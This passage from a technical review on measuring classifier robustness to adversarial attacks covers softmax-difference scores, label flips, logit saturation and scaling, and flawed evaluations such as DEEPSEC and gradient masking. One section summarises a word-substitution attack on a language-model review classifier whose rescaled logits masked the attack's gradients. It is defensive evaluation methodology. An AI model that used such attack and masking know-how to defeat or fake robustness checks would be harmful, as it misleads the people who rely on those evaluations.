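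Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used the published network and evaluation code and found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Their own PGD attack, run for up to 1,000 steps, lowered it to 0.6% and made the network predict the attack's target class on 98.6% of images. Untargeted attacks lowered accuracy to 0.1%. In plots of the loss around test images, the surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's, which may explain why PGD needed more steps to succeed. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the published network but said that their own figures came from other, unreleased models.

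Calling logit pairing as a whole "broken" is slightly too strong, because some robustness survived the strongest attack that Mosbach and colleagues ran on networks they trained with it. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255, accuracy was 10.7% with logit pairing, against 7.3% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. They couldn't tell whether this small gain was real or came from a distorted loss surface. A version that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller image set, did much worse. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% under an attack with 10 steps to 3.6% under one with 400 steps and 100 restarts.

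A network can learn to keep its outputs stable under the attack used in training, yet its outputs can still change completely under a longer attack. Anyone who trains a network to have a high R should therefore expect the R measured with the training attack to be the least reliable.

### Rounding errors in the gradient

Even without an unusual defence, rounding can mask the cross-entropy gradient on a confidently classified image. With two classes and a logit margin of 17, the less likely class has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Adding that to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1, so the computer stores the true class's probability as 1 and that class's part of the gradient as 0.

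Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analysed these errors and proposed a remedy. (This is not the Yu who led the work on ψ.) Before each step, the attacker multiplies all the logits by c = t/Δ, where Δ is the current logit margin, treated as a constant. This sets the margin to t. While the network still classifies the image correctly, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to

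c · (1 − p₁)

where p₁ is the top class's probability after the scaling. A small t makes c small, and a large t makes 1 − p₁ small, so the best value lies in between. With two classes it solves t = 1 + e⁻ᵗ, which gives t ≈ 1.28. For the margin of 17, the factor rises from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.016, roughly 400,000 times larger. With more classes the best t depends on all the logits, so the attack recalculates it at every step.

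Replacing plain cross-entropy with the scaled version in 100-step PGD had the largest effect on a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell from 79.12% to 40.12%, close to AutoAttack's 39.77%. On the 14 other CIFAR-10 models tested at L∞ 8/255, the change lowered accuracy by between 0.6 and 3.2 points. On MNIST the drop was below 0.3 points, and one model showed none.

Most of the benefit comes from having some sensible scale. An earlier version with t fixed at 1 came within 0.2 points of the new one on all the CIFAR-10 models. On the network with the 39-point gain, an attack on the plain logit margin did as well as either, at 40.07% accuracy, because it avoids the exponentials. Rounding, which Yu, Xu and colleagues describe as a root cause of overestimated robustness, can't be the only cause, because another CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 47.05% under their attack and 39.76% under AutoAttack.

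These errors are worst where the logit margin is largest, so a plain cross-entropy attack is most likely to fail on the most confident images and give them a high R that may overstate their robustness. The scaling should be used only in the attack's loss, because computing q from the scaled logits would score a different classifier.

### How good current attacks are

The choice of software can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench results for 102 attacks on nine networks. The benchmark limits the number of queries each attack can make and compares its results with the best that any of the attacks found on each image. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best result at every budget. One of the PGD variants in AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness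 Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. AttackBench keeps the best perturbation found during a run, while many libraries return the last one.

Different attacks fail on different images, so combining them helps. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks by repeatedly adding whichever attack or extra queries gave the most improvement per query. They chose the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries and an L2 budget, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13, lowering robust accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. At the standard L∞ budgets, they matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13, and AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points more on average. All the attacks in the pool need gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could make the whole ensemble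 fail.

Xie and colleagues came close to AutoAttack's results with a single attack, in about 3% of the running time. In its first steps, the attack either raises the strongest wrong class's probability or lowers the true class's, and then it maximises the difference between the two. Adding a second attack with nine targets per image took a quarter of AutoAttack's time and gave a lower accuracy on all 29 models, by at most 0.15 points. Sixteen additional attacks lowered one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 67.07%, compared with 68.06% under AutoAttack.

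The speed allowed them to attack ImageNet models on a million web images. The images had no labels, so they counted an attack as successful whenever it changed the model's original prediction. D also uses that prediction as its reference point. They report a significant gap between robustness on this set and on the usual ImageNet test images, so even a good attack may give a poor estimate for other images if it is run only on a small test set.

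Strong attacks now agree to within about a point on label flips for well-studied robust models. The agreement may not extend to D, because all these comparisons count an attack as fully successful once it flips the label, even if only barely.

### Replayed attacks and averages

DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling and colleagues published in 2019 to compare attacks and defences, is an example of what to avoid. Carlini (2019) found in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* that the platform created adversarial images on an undefended network and replayed them on the defended ones. This tests whether attacks transfer between networks, but a real attacker with access to the defended network would attack it directly. A replayed image still gives a valid but loose lower bound on D*.

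DEEPSEC also averaged over attacks, although an attacker would use whichever works best. Suppose three attacks on one image give a D of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94. Averaging them gives an R of 0.66, but the third attack proves that R* is at most 0.06. Some of DEEPSEC's averages also mixed different norms. Carlini describes such an average as modeling an attacker who picks first the norm and then the attack at random.

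The evaluator has to take the worst result for each image before averaging over images. Suppose attack 1 gives a D of 0.9 and 0.1 on two images, and attack 2 gives 0.2 and 0.8. Each attack averages 0.5, so using either one for the whole set gives an R of 0.5. Using the stronger attack for each image gives an average D of 0.85 and an R of 0.15.

Several of Carlini's other findings would also distort R:

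- DEEPSEC's version of FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.3, while his own succeeded on 66% against the same model.
- When he ran the DEEPSEC version 16 times, its success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, but the paper had no error bars.
- One attack seemed less likely to succeed with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, which shouldn't happen to an attacker who has strictly more options.
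- The success rates of two attacks on the same defence came from different sets of images, 134 for one and 1,000 for the other, so they weren't comparable.

### A measurement procedure

The following steps put these findings together. No published experiment is known to have tested them as a package for softmax robustness.

1. Choose the norm, the budget ε and the distance, and run the classifier on the original input to get p. Switch off any randomness in the classifier. Otherwise the largest D over many tries may reflect noise, and the lower-bound argument fails.
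2. Attack the classifier you are scoring, with at least 100 steps of PGD from several random starts. Try more than one step size, and let each run use all its steps even after the label flips.
3. Repeat this with different objectives: cross-entropy with rescaled logits, the logit or probability margin, and D itself. Add targeted runs, including some at classes with a low clean probability.
4. Add an attack that doesn't use gradients, and a minimum-norm attack. If the minimum-norm attack ends inside the budget, use its result as a new starting point for step 2.
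5. At every point that any attack visits within the budget, compute q from the original, unscaled logits, and then D. Score the point with the largest D, which need not be the last point or the first to flip the label. Record separately whether any point flipped the label.
6. Double the steps and restarts, and continue until D stops rising. Spend this effort on the images with a high R, since an image with a D of 0.98 has almost no room left to change.
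7. Repeat at a smaller and a larger ε, and begin each larger search from the best points of the smaller one. D then can't fall as ε grows.
8. Report R for each image as an upper bound, with the norm, ε, distance, objectives, targets, steps, step sizes, restarts, software and numerical precision. For a set of images, give the spread of R as well as its average, the accuracy before and after the attack, and the amount by which D rose in the last doubling.

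## When do the score and the label flip disagree?

The softmax difference D and the label flip both depend on the classifier's output before the attack, p, and after it, q. A very small D rules out a flip, and a very large one guarantees it. In between, the same D can occur with or without a flip, and the two measures can rank two images in opposite orders.

### The smallest D that can flip a label

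Let class 1 be the clean prediction and let the gap g = p₁ − p₂ be its lead over the runner-up. For the label to flip, some other class has to overtake class 1, so it has to make up a deficit of at least g. D is the total probability that moves between classes, so class 1 can't lose more than D and its rival can't gain more than D. Together these changes close at most 2D of the deficit, which means that a flip requires

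D ≥ g/2

The smallest shift that can bring the label to the point of flipping moves half the gap straight from class 1 to the runner-up, which leaves the two tied. In the earlier example with clean logits of 4, 2 and 0, the gap was 0.75, so a flip needed a D of at least 0.375. The attack reached only 0.335, so it couldn't have flipped the label, whichever classes gained the probability.

This is not a certificate for the image, because a stronger attack might find a larger D.

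Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, prove a similar bound for the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that has KL as a limiting case. In that limit, a flip requires

KL(q‖p) ≥ −ln( 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)² )

For the same example this comes to 0.43 nats, and the attack reached 0.33. The KL bound depends on more than the gap. A two-class output of (0.75, 0.25) and a ten-class output with 0.55 on the top class and 0.05 on each other class both have a gap of 0.50, so flipping either label takes a D of 0.25. But the flip takes 0.14 nats for the two-class output and 0.31 for the ten-class output.

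Li, Wang and colleagues get a certificate from their bound because their classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and measures the share of copies assigned to each class. The noise limits how far a perturbation of a given L2 size can shift those shares, so a large enough lead guarantees that the prediction won't change for perturbations up to a known size. An ordinary softmax output has no such limit, and a lead of 0.98 may disappear after a tiny change to the image.

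### The range in which D doesn't decide

With K classes, the label must flip if the probability of class 1 falls below 1/K, because the other K − 1 probabilities then sum to more than (K − 1)/K and at least one of them must exceed 1/K. The label cannot flip if class 1 stays above one half. Between 1/K and one half, whether it flips depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes.

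If the label doesn't flip, class 1 has at least 1/K of the probability in both outputs. That share doesn't move, so D is at most 1 − 1/K. Only a larger D guarantees a flip. The limit is 0.9 for ten classes and 0.999 for ImageNet's 1,000, so in practice D alone will rarely prove that a label flipped.

The same D can occur with or without a label flip. In the earlier example, the clean output was (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). If an attack moves 0.45 from class 1 to class 2, the output becomes (0.417, 0.567, 0.016) and the label flips. If the attack instead splits that 0.45 between classes 2 and 3, the output could become (0.417, 0.317, 0.266), which leaves class 1 on top.

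With two classes, the label flips exactly when the original class's probability falls below one half. If the attack lowers that probability, D and the clean confidence together determine whether the label flips, but D alone does not. For example, a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 flips the label with a D of 0.10, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 has a D of 0.39 and leaves the label unchanged.

### Two images in opposite orders

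By comparison, an attack with the same budget as the one on the confident image above moves a near-tie image's logits from (2.1, 2.0, 0) to (2.0, 2.1, 0).

| | Confident image | Near-tie image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean softmax | (0.867, 0.117, 0.016) | (0.493, 0.446, 0.060) |
| Attacked softmax | (0.532, 0.436, 0.032) | (0.446, 0.493, 0.060) |
| D needed for a flip | 0.375 | 0.023 |
| Measured D | 0.335 | 0.047 |
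| R | 0.665 | 0.953 |
| Label flip | No | Yes |

The confident image is far more fragile than the near-tie image when measured by R, but only the near-tie image's label flips. Which measure is right depends on how the output is used.

If a program files each photograph under its top class and discards the probabilities, only the near-tie image ends up in the wrong place. The large shift in the other image's probabilities has no effect.

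Now suppose the program acts only on predictions with a probability of at least 0.8 and sends the rest to a person. It acts on the confident image before the attack but sends it to a person afterwards. It sends the near-tie image to a person both times, so the label flip doesn't change what the program does.

A third program might use the probabilities to weigh costs. Suppose going ahead costs 100 if the object is really class 2 and nothing otherwise. The attack raises the expected cost from 11.7 to 43.6 for the confident image, and from 44.6 to 49.3 for the near-tie image. If all costs lie between 0 and 100, an attack can't change the expected cost of any action by more than 100 × D. This gives D a practical meaning that the flip lacks, if the probabilities are accurate enough to use this way.

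The near-tie image's clean output already showed that its prediction was doubtful. The confident image looked safe before the attack, so we learn more from attacking it.

### Success rates near 0% or 100%

The flip rate separates networks poorly when almost every attack succeeds. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) tested five ImageNet networks, one undefended and four with defences. The networks' accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 40.6% to 82.3%, but under AutoAttack all five scored between 0.0% and 1.5%. A continuous score could still distinguish a network whose predictions shift slightly from one whose predictions shift a lot.

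D won't always separate examples better than the label flip does, because D has a ceiling too. In *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019), a CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.99 on unaltered images from the ten classes. After a targeted attack, it classified them all as cats, with a mean confidence of 1.00. For a typical image that wasn't a cat, D would be about 0.99, so it would separate these images no better than the flip does. (The top confidence alone would not reveal the attack.) An evaluator can learn more by reducing ε until some labels stop flipping.

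The continuous score has a clearer advantage when almost no labels flip. It can still pick out images like the confident one above.

D also applies to inputs that belong to none of the classes, where accuracy has no meaning because no answer is correct. Sehwag and colleagues gave the same network such images and got a mean confidence of 0.53, spread over several classes. After the attack, the network classified them as cats with a confidence of 1.00. D would be at least 0.5 for a typical image.

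The label flip is a better measure than the score when only the decision matters. It can be computed from the predicted labels alone, and it leaves out changes in probability that can't affect the decision.

### Confidence and noise tolerance

Several published metrics combine the two ideas by measuring probabilities on the images whose predicted label an attack flips. Guo and colleagues include three of them in a set of 23 robustness metrics. Let m be the number of successful attacks, b the wrong class that the network predicts after the attack, and y the true class. Each sum runs over the m successful attacks.

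- Average confidence of adversarial class: ACAC = (1/m) Σ q_b
- Average confidence of true class: ACTC = (1/m) Σ q_y
- Noise tolerance estimation: NTE = (1/m) Σ (q_b − the largest other q)

The near-tie image would contribute 0.493 to ACAC, 0.446 to ACTC and 0.047 to NTE. The confident image would contribute to none of them, because its label didn't flip.

The name "noise tolerance" is confusing because it refers to how much noise the adversarial image can tolerate before the attack stops working, so a high value is bad for the network. The formula printed in Guo and colleagues also uses the prediction on the clean image, where their description uses the misclassified class. Taken literally, the formula would make NTE negative for every successful attack on a correctly classified image.

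Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) had already used this quantity as an attacker's objective in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*. They wanted adversarial images that would still be misclassified after compression and other everyday changes. Their example is two altered versions of one picture, both classified as a ship with probability 0.6 but with different gaps to the next class. After JPEG compression, the version with the larger gap was still classified as a ship, with probability 0.5, while the other was classified as a dog, with probability 0.52. One pair of images is weak evidence, but the bound on D supports the reasoning, because undoing a flip changes the label again and so requires a D of at least half the gap.

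None of the three metrics uses the clean output. An example whose true-class probability falls to 0.30 contributes the same amount to ACTC whether that probability started at 0.95 or 0.40, although D is at least 0.65 in the first case and may be only 0.10 in the second.

### The bias from counting only successes

Averaging only over successful attacks can make a stronger attack look weaker. Suppose one attack flips 50 of 100 images with an average confidence of 0.90 in the wrong class. A stronger attack does the same to those 50 and also flips 30 harder images, with an average confidence of 0.60. ACAC falls from 0.90 to 0.79, even though the stronger attack did at least as much damage to every image.

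Defences cause the reverse problem. If a defence prevents all the label flips that would only just have succeeded, the average covers only the worst failures, so ACAC rises even though the network has improved. Guo and colleagues conclude that standard adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable because they show high confidence in the wrong classes and low confidence in the true ones. These confidence levels may be partly due to which images are included in the average. On CIFAR-10, their undefended network got every image wrong under AutoAttack, while their most robust one got 50.3% right, so its average leaves out about half of the images.

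*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method and reported both error and confidence. These earliest results with the attack already show why the two should be reported together. The table gives the paper's MNIST results at an L∞ budget of 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last column multiplies error by confidence, which gives the average probability on a wrong prediction over all images, counting zero for each image the network still got right.

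| Network | Error | Confidence on mistakes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% | 79.2% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% | 87.3% |
| Maxout, adversarially trained | 17.9% | 81.4% | 14.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The shallow classifier made more mistakes than the maxout network (an early type of deep network), but the maxout network was more confident in its mistakes. Adversarial training cut the error rate by four-fifths. Its effect on confidence looks modest by comparison, because confidence is averaged only over mistakes, which leaves out the images that are classified correctly because of the training.

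The RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a learned centre, misclassified more than half of the images, but with almost no confidence. A program that ignored low-confidence predictions would have avoided most of those errors. The network's confidence can fall this low because its probabilities don't have to sum to 1, whereas a ten-class softmax always gives its top class at least 10%.

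These figures are outdated as measurements of robustness because later attacks are much stronger, but the problem with averaging over mistakes remains. The average is undefined when a classifier makes no mistakes, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted of their RBF network on random noise.

A simple remedy is to compute the probabilities on every image that the network classified correctly before the attack, whether or not the attack succeeded, and to report the flip rate as well. To compare two networks, an evaluator should use the images that both classified correctly before the attack.

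### Ranking metrics

A flip from one breed of poodle to another is a smaller error than a flip from a poodle to a snowmobile. *Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks using NDCG and reciprocal rank* (Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun, 2022) captures this difference with two metrics adapted from search engines, which treat the classes as a ranked list, like search results.

The simpler one, defense reciprocal rank (DRR), depends on where the original class ends up. If that class has rank r and probability q₁ after the attack, then

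DRR = (1 + q₁) / (r + 1)

The DRR score is zero if the class drops out of the top few, usually the top five. At rank r it lies between 1/(r + 1) and 1/r, so a flipped image never scores above one that kept its label, however confident the classifier is. The confident image scores 0.77 and the near-tie image 0.48, so DRR ranks them in the opposite order from R. But DRR ignores the clean probability, so the confident image would have scored 0.77 even if its top class had started at 0.54 instead of 0.87.

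The other metric, based on normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), uses the clean output to decide how wrong each new prediction is:

1. Keep the classes whose clean softmax probability is above a threshold, such as 0.01.
2. Rescale the clean logits so that they run from 0 to 1, and divide those of the kept classes by their sum. The results are the relevance scores. All other classes get zero.
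3. Sort the classes by their probability after the attack. Each class keeps its clean relevance score.
4. Add up (2^relevance − 1) / log₂(1 + i) over the positions i in the new list, down to a chosen position.
5. Divide by the same sum for the clean list. An unchanged order gives 1.

In the main example, a network gives a photograph of a toy poodle 0.62 for "toy poodle" and 0.37 for "miniature poodle". FGSM changes these to 0.428 and 0.566. The label flips, but the two breeds had nearly equal relevance, so NDCG at the first position falls only to 0.977. DRR is 0.476. A targeted attack by Carlini and Wagner's method makes "snowmobile" the top class and pushes "toy poodle" to eleventh place, so both metrics fall to zero.

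The softmax difference also separates these two attacks. From the printed probabilities, D is about 0.20 for FGSM and 0.98 for the targeted attack. ACAC would be badly misleading here, because "snowmobile" is the top class with a probability of just 0.005. The attack spread the probability thinly over hundreds of classes, which destroyed the original prediction without producing a confident wrong one.

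Brama and colleagues tested five attacks on an ImageNet network, using about 550 image pairs for each. Both metrics separated the attacks from one another and from unaltered images. Targeted attacks disturbed the whole list, while untargeted ones mostly rearranged the top. Accuracy couldn't separate the attacks, but only because the experiment excluded failed attacks, which made accuracy zero for all five. When the researchers compared defences, accuracy separated them well. Bit-depth reduction and adversarial training restored more than half of the correct labels after untargeted attacks, and dropout restored about 20%.

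It is therefore still unclear whether ranking metrics are better than D. They add information about which class gained the probability, but D already reflects some of that, since a class that starts further below the top class needs a larger D to overtake it. Brama and colleagues also warn that their metrics can't assess a network's risk from unknown attacks.

### A study in which confidence and accuracy part

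In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), Li, Fan and colleagues tested Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that networks are vulnerable because they behave so linearly that many tiny pixel changes add up. The conclusion depended on which measure they used.

To weaken this effect, Li, Fan and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, and attacked each network with FGSM at increasing budgets. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, so no amount of weight decay was consistently better, but the curves for average confidence on the attacked images were well separated. In their presentation slides, also titled *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, they call the result "not conclusive at the accuracy level" but a "clear correlation at the confidence level".

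The confidence curves also had a small bounce near a budget of 0.14. In Li, Fan and colleagues' explanation, a weak attack mainly lowers the probability of the correct class, and a stronger one raises the probability of the wrong class once the label has flipped. The top confidence therefore falls before the flip and rises after it, so it can have the same value on both sides. D avoids this ambiguity because it compares the whole output with the clean output.

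They found a similar split when they replaced the softmax with separate outputs that don't have to sum to 1. Without the softmax, confidence under attack was lower, and accuracy fell more slowly at budgets below 0.1 but ended up lower at larger ones.

The weight-decay result is weak evidence about linearity. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions, the opposite of what the linear explanation assumes. Weight decay may also affect confidence more directly, by shrinking the logits. If it shrank them all in proportion, confidence would fall, but the network would be no less linear. Its predicted labels would also stay the same on both clean and attacked inputs. Differences in logit scale could therefore separate the confidence curves even if the networks were equally easy to fool.

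## How do saturation and output scale distort the score?

The softmax function turns large differences between logits into tiny differences between probabilities. Once one logit is far ahead of the others, its class has almost all the probability, and a larger lead adds almost nothing. This effect is called saturation. With two classes, the top probability depends only on the logit margin m:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

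The slope of this curve, p(1 − p), gives the change in probability for a small change in the margin.

| Logit margin | Top probability | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 |

Saturation makes D understate damage when the label doesn't flip. An attack that cuts the margin by 60%, from 20 to 8, has a D of only 0.0003, while one that cuts it from 2 to 1 has a D of 0.15. Saturation also makes D understate how far an attack moves the margin after a flip. If the margin starts at 5, reversing it to −5 gives a D of 0.987, and pushing it on to −500 only raises D to 0.993.

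### Over-optimised adversarial examples

Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) used this second effect to argue that the softmax output is a poor indicator of an adversarial example's strength. They started from a photograph that ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, classified as an arctic fox with a confidence of 0.99, and made three altered versions that it classified as a radio with a confidence of 1. The top logits for the three versions were about 100, 500 and 4,000. On the same network, no image in the ImageNet validation set had a logit above about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23. Ozbulak and colleagues call such altered images over-optimised, because the attack continued long after the confidence had reached its maximum.

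In their other case, a strong attack produces a low confidence. The attack raises the logits of two wrong classes together, so those classes split the probability. The top confidence can then stay just above 0.5 however large both logits become.

To test whether this matters, they measured how often altered images also fooled a network that the attack had not used. They took 2,500 ImageNet images that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly, attacked each network for more than 500 steps, and tested the image from each step on the other two. With one target class, confidence jumped to 100% almost immediately, while the share of images that fooled the other networks kept rising. With two target classes, confidence on VGG-16 stayed near 60% as the share that fooled ResNet-50 rose. Results were similar for the other pairs of networks.

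Ozbulak and colleagues set no limit on the size of the perturbation, so part of the rise in transfer may come from larger changes to the images. For each pair of networks, they also removed the 200 to 500 images that still didn't transfer after 500 steps, so the curves had to reach 100%.

D is at least 0.99 for all three "radio" images, so it can't distinguish a logit of 100 from one of 4,000. But it stays high when the probability is split between two wrong classes. When a photograph starts as an apple with a confidence of 0.95 and ends with 0.6 on one wrong class and 0.4 on another, D is at least 0.95, provided neither wrong class had more than a trace of probability before.

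Extreme logits can also give an attack away. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, set a threshold for each class from the logits of correctly classified training images:

threshold = Q₃ + k · (Q₃ − Q₁)

An image counts as adversarial if its top logit exceeds a threshold set by k and by Q₁ and Q₃, the 25th and 75th percentiles. At k = 3, the false alarm rate was at most 0.07% on each of five networks. Of the range between zero and the highest adversarial logit, 26% lay above the threshold for an MNIST network, 68% for a CIFAR-10 network and 89% for Inception-v3 on ImageNet.

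Those percentages measure how much of the logit range lies above the threshold, not how many attacks the method catches. If the highest adversarial logit is 100 and the threshold is 21, the method covers 79% of the range, but it catches nothing if every attack stops at 20. The 2019 paper acknowledges that an attacker who knows the threshold can keep the logits below it, and proposes the method only as a first check that takes little computation.

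### Multiplying all the logits

Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number changes D but doesn't change any predicted label. The table shows the effect of four such factors on D for the confident image and the near-tie image from the earlier comparison, with the attacked inputs kept fixed. For both images, D equals the drop in the top class's probability.

| Factor | Confident image, clean | Confident image, attacked | Confident image, D | Near-tie image, D |
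|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.506 | 0.409 | 0.098 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.532 | 0.335 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.690 | 0.310 | 0.197 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 0.664 |

For the confident image, D rises as the factor grows, peaks at about 0.39 for a factor a little below 2, and then falls. A small factor pushes both outputs toward equal probabilities for all classes, so the two can't differ by much. A large factor pushes both toward certainty in class 1, because class 1 still has the highest logit after the attack.

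The attack flips the near-tie image's label, so its D keeps rising toward 1. The two images swap order at a scale factor between 5 and 6. Output scale can therefore reverse the order of two images on the same network without changing any label or attacked input.

When the logits are multiplied by a very large factor, D is almost 1 for every image whose label flips and almost 0 for the rest, so it shows little more than whether the label changed. With a very small factor, D depends almost entirely on how much the logits changed and hardly at all on the clean prediction. Intermediate scales mix these two measurements, and in most networks the scale is a by-product of training.

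Counting flips avoids this problem, because multiplying the logits by a positive constant doesn't change how a given image is classified. The scale can still affect which images an attack finds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplied one defended network's logits by 10 during the attack, which lowered its accuracy by about 11%. Some attacks return the same image at every scale, as *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves for the minimum-norm attack used in AutoAttack. D would still vary with the scale even with these attacks.

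In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the logits of a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. All three versions of the model classified 88.96% of the unaltered reviews correctly. The attack replaces words in the review.

| Version | Mean confidence, clean | Mean confidence, attacked | Accuracy under attack |
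|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 86.04% | 20.42% |
| Sharpened (larger logits) | 99.98% | 99.95% | 59.29% |
| Flattened (smaller logits) | 50.00007% | 50.00004% | 25.17% |

The sharpened version appeared almost three times as accurate under attack, but only because saturation had hidden the changes in probability that the attack uses to guide its search. The gain largely disappeared when Raina and colleagues corrected the scale.

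The paper doesn't report D, but for a review that has these average confidences and whose label flips, D would be 0.83 on the original, 0.999 on the sharpened version and about 0.000001 on the flattened one. On the flattened version, R would round to 1 for every review, although the attack leaves only a quarter of them correctly classified.

### Adversarial training

Common training methods change the scale of a network's logits, so this matters even when nobody rescales the network on purpose. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compares ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The ordinary networks had 94.5% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, while the adversarially trained ones had 74.0% and 41.5%. The adversarially trained networks also had smaller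 maximum logits and smaller logit margins. Their distribution of margins peaked at zero, with "few gaps larger than five". A margin of 5 gives a confidence of 0.993 with two classes, and a lower confidence with more classes.

Late in training, the margins of the two kinds of network became very similar on the training images, but the adversarially trained networks kept smaller margins on the test images.

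It may seem odd that a robust network has a smaller lead to defend. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, explain it with an approximation that treats the network as linear near the image. The smallest L∞ perturbation that flips the label from class y to class j is then

ε_L = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

The numerator is the lead in logits, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the two logits' gradients, which is the fastest rate at which an attacker can close that lead. On MNIST, adversarial training shrank both, but the denominator far more, so the distance to a flip grew. The lead shrinks because the network gets many attacked training images wrong, and the cross-entropy loss heavily penalises confident mistakes.

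Output scale biases a comparison between networks, and the direction of the bias depends on whether the attack flips the label. Suppose there are two classes, an ordinary network has a margin of 10, an adversarially trained one has a margin of 2, and an attack changes both margins by the same proportion. If the attack halves both margins, D is 0.007 for the ordinary network and 0.15 for the adversarially trained one, so the adversarially trained network looks more fragile. If the attack reverses the sign of both, D is 0.9999 for the ordinary network and 0.76 for the adversarially trained one, so the adversarially trained network looks more robust.

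*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) found lower confidence across 71 robust models than in ordinary models with the same architectures. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, it reports a mean calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.19 for the robust models and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. The 0.67 figure is hard to interpret as an average, because a network that is right 95% of the time and overconfident throughout can't be off by more than 0.05 on average. The paper's general formula also covers the largest error in any confidence range, which could be that high.

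Architecture also affects the score. Four of the CIFAR-10 models had much lower confidence than the rest. They came from two architectures, each with and without adversarial training. One normalises the features and weights in the softmax layer, and the other combines three networks. A low D on such a model may have little to do with its resistance to attack.

### Label smoothing and training temperature

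Label smoothing changes the training targets from 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest to 1 − α + α/k for the true class and α/k for every other class, where α is the amount of smoothing and k is the number of classes. Ordinary cross-entropy on a correctly classified image keeps falling as the logit margin grows, but with smoothing it is lowest at a finite margin. For ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01, and the loss is lowest at a margin of ln 91, or about 4.5. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) describes this effect as squeezing the logits.

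Shafahi and colleagues used a much stronger α of 0.75 in some MNIST experiments, which makes the targets 0.325 for the correct class and 0.075 for each of the others. Suppose a network matches these targets exactly, and an attack changes its output from the target for one class to the target for another. The label flips and the top probability stays at 0.325, but D is only 0.25 and R is 0.75. In general, such a swap gives D = 1 − α.

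Label smoothing alone slightly reduced robustness in their experiments, because the logit margins shrank at least as much as the gradients, which is close to a pure rescaling. They reported much better results after adding random noise to the training images. But Seguin and colleagues cite several studies in which label smoothing misled gradient attacks and protected against only a few kinds of attack.

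Training at a high temperature has the opposite effect and leaves the network with much larger logits, as in defensive distillation. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained networks at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and tested them all at a temperature of 1. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

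| Network | Training temperature | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |
| Vision transformer | 1 | 98.29% | 0% | 31.69% |
| Vision transformer | 10 | 98.06% | 89.07% | 31.89% |

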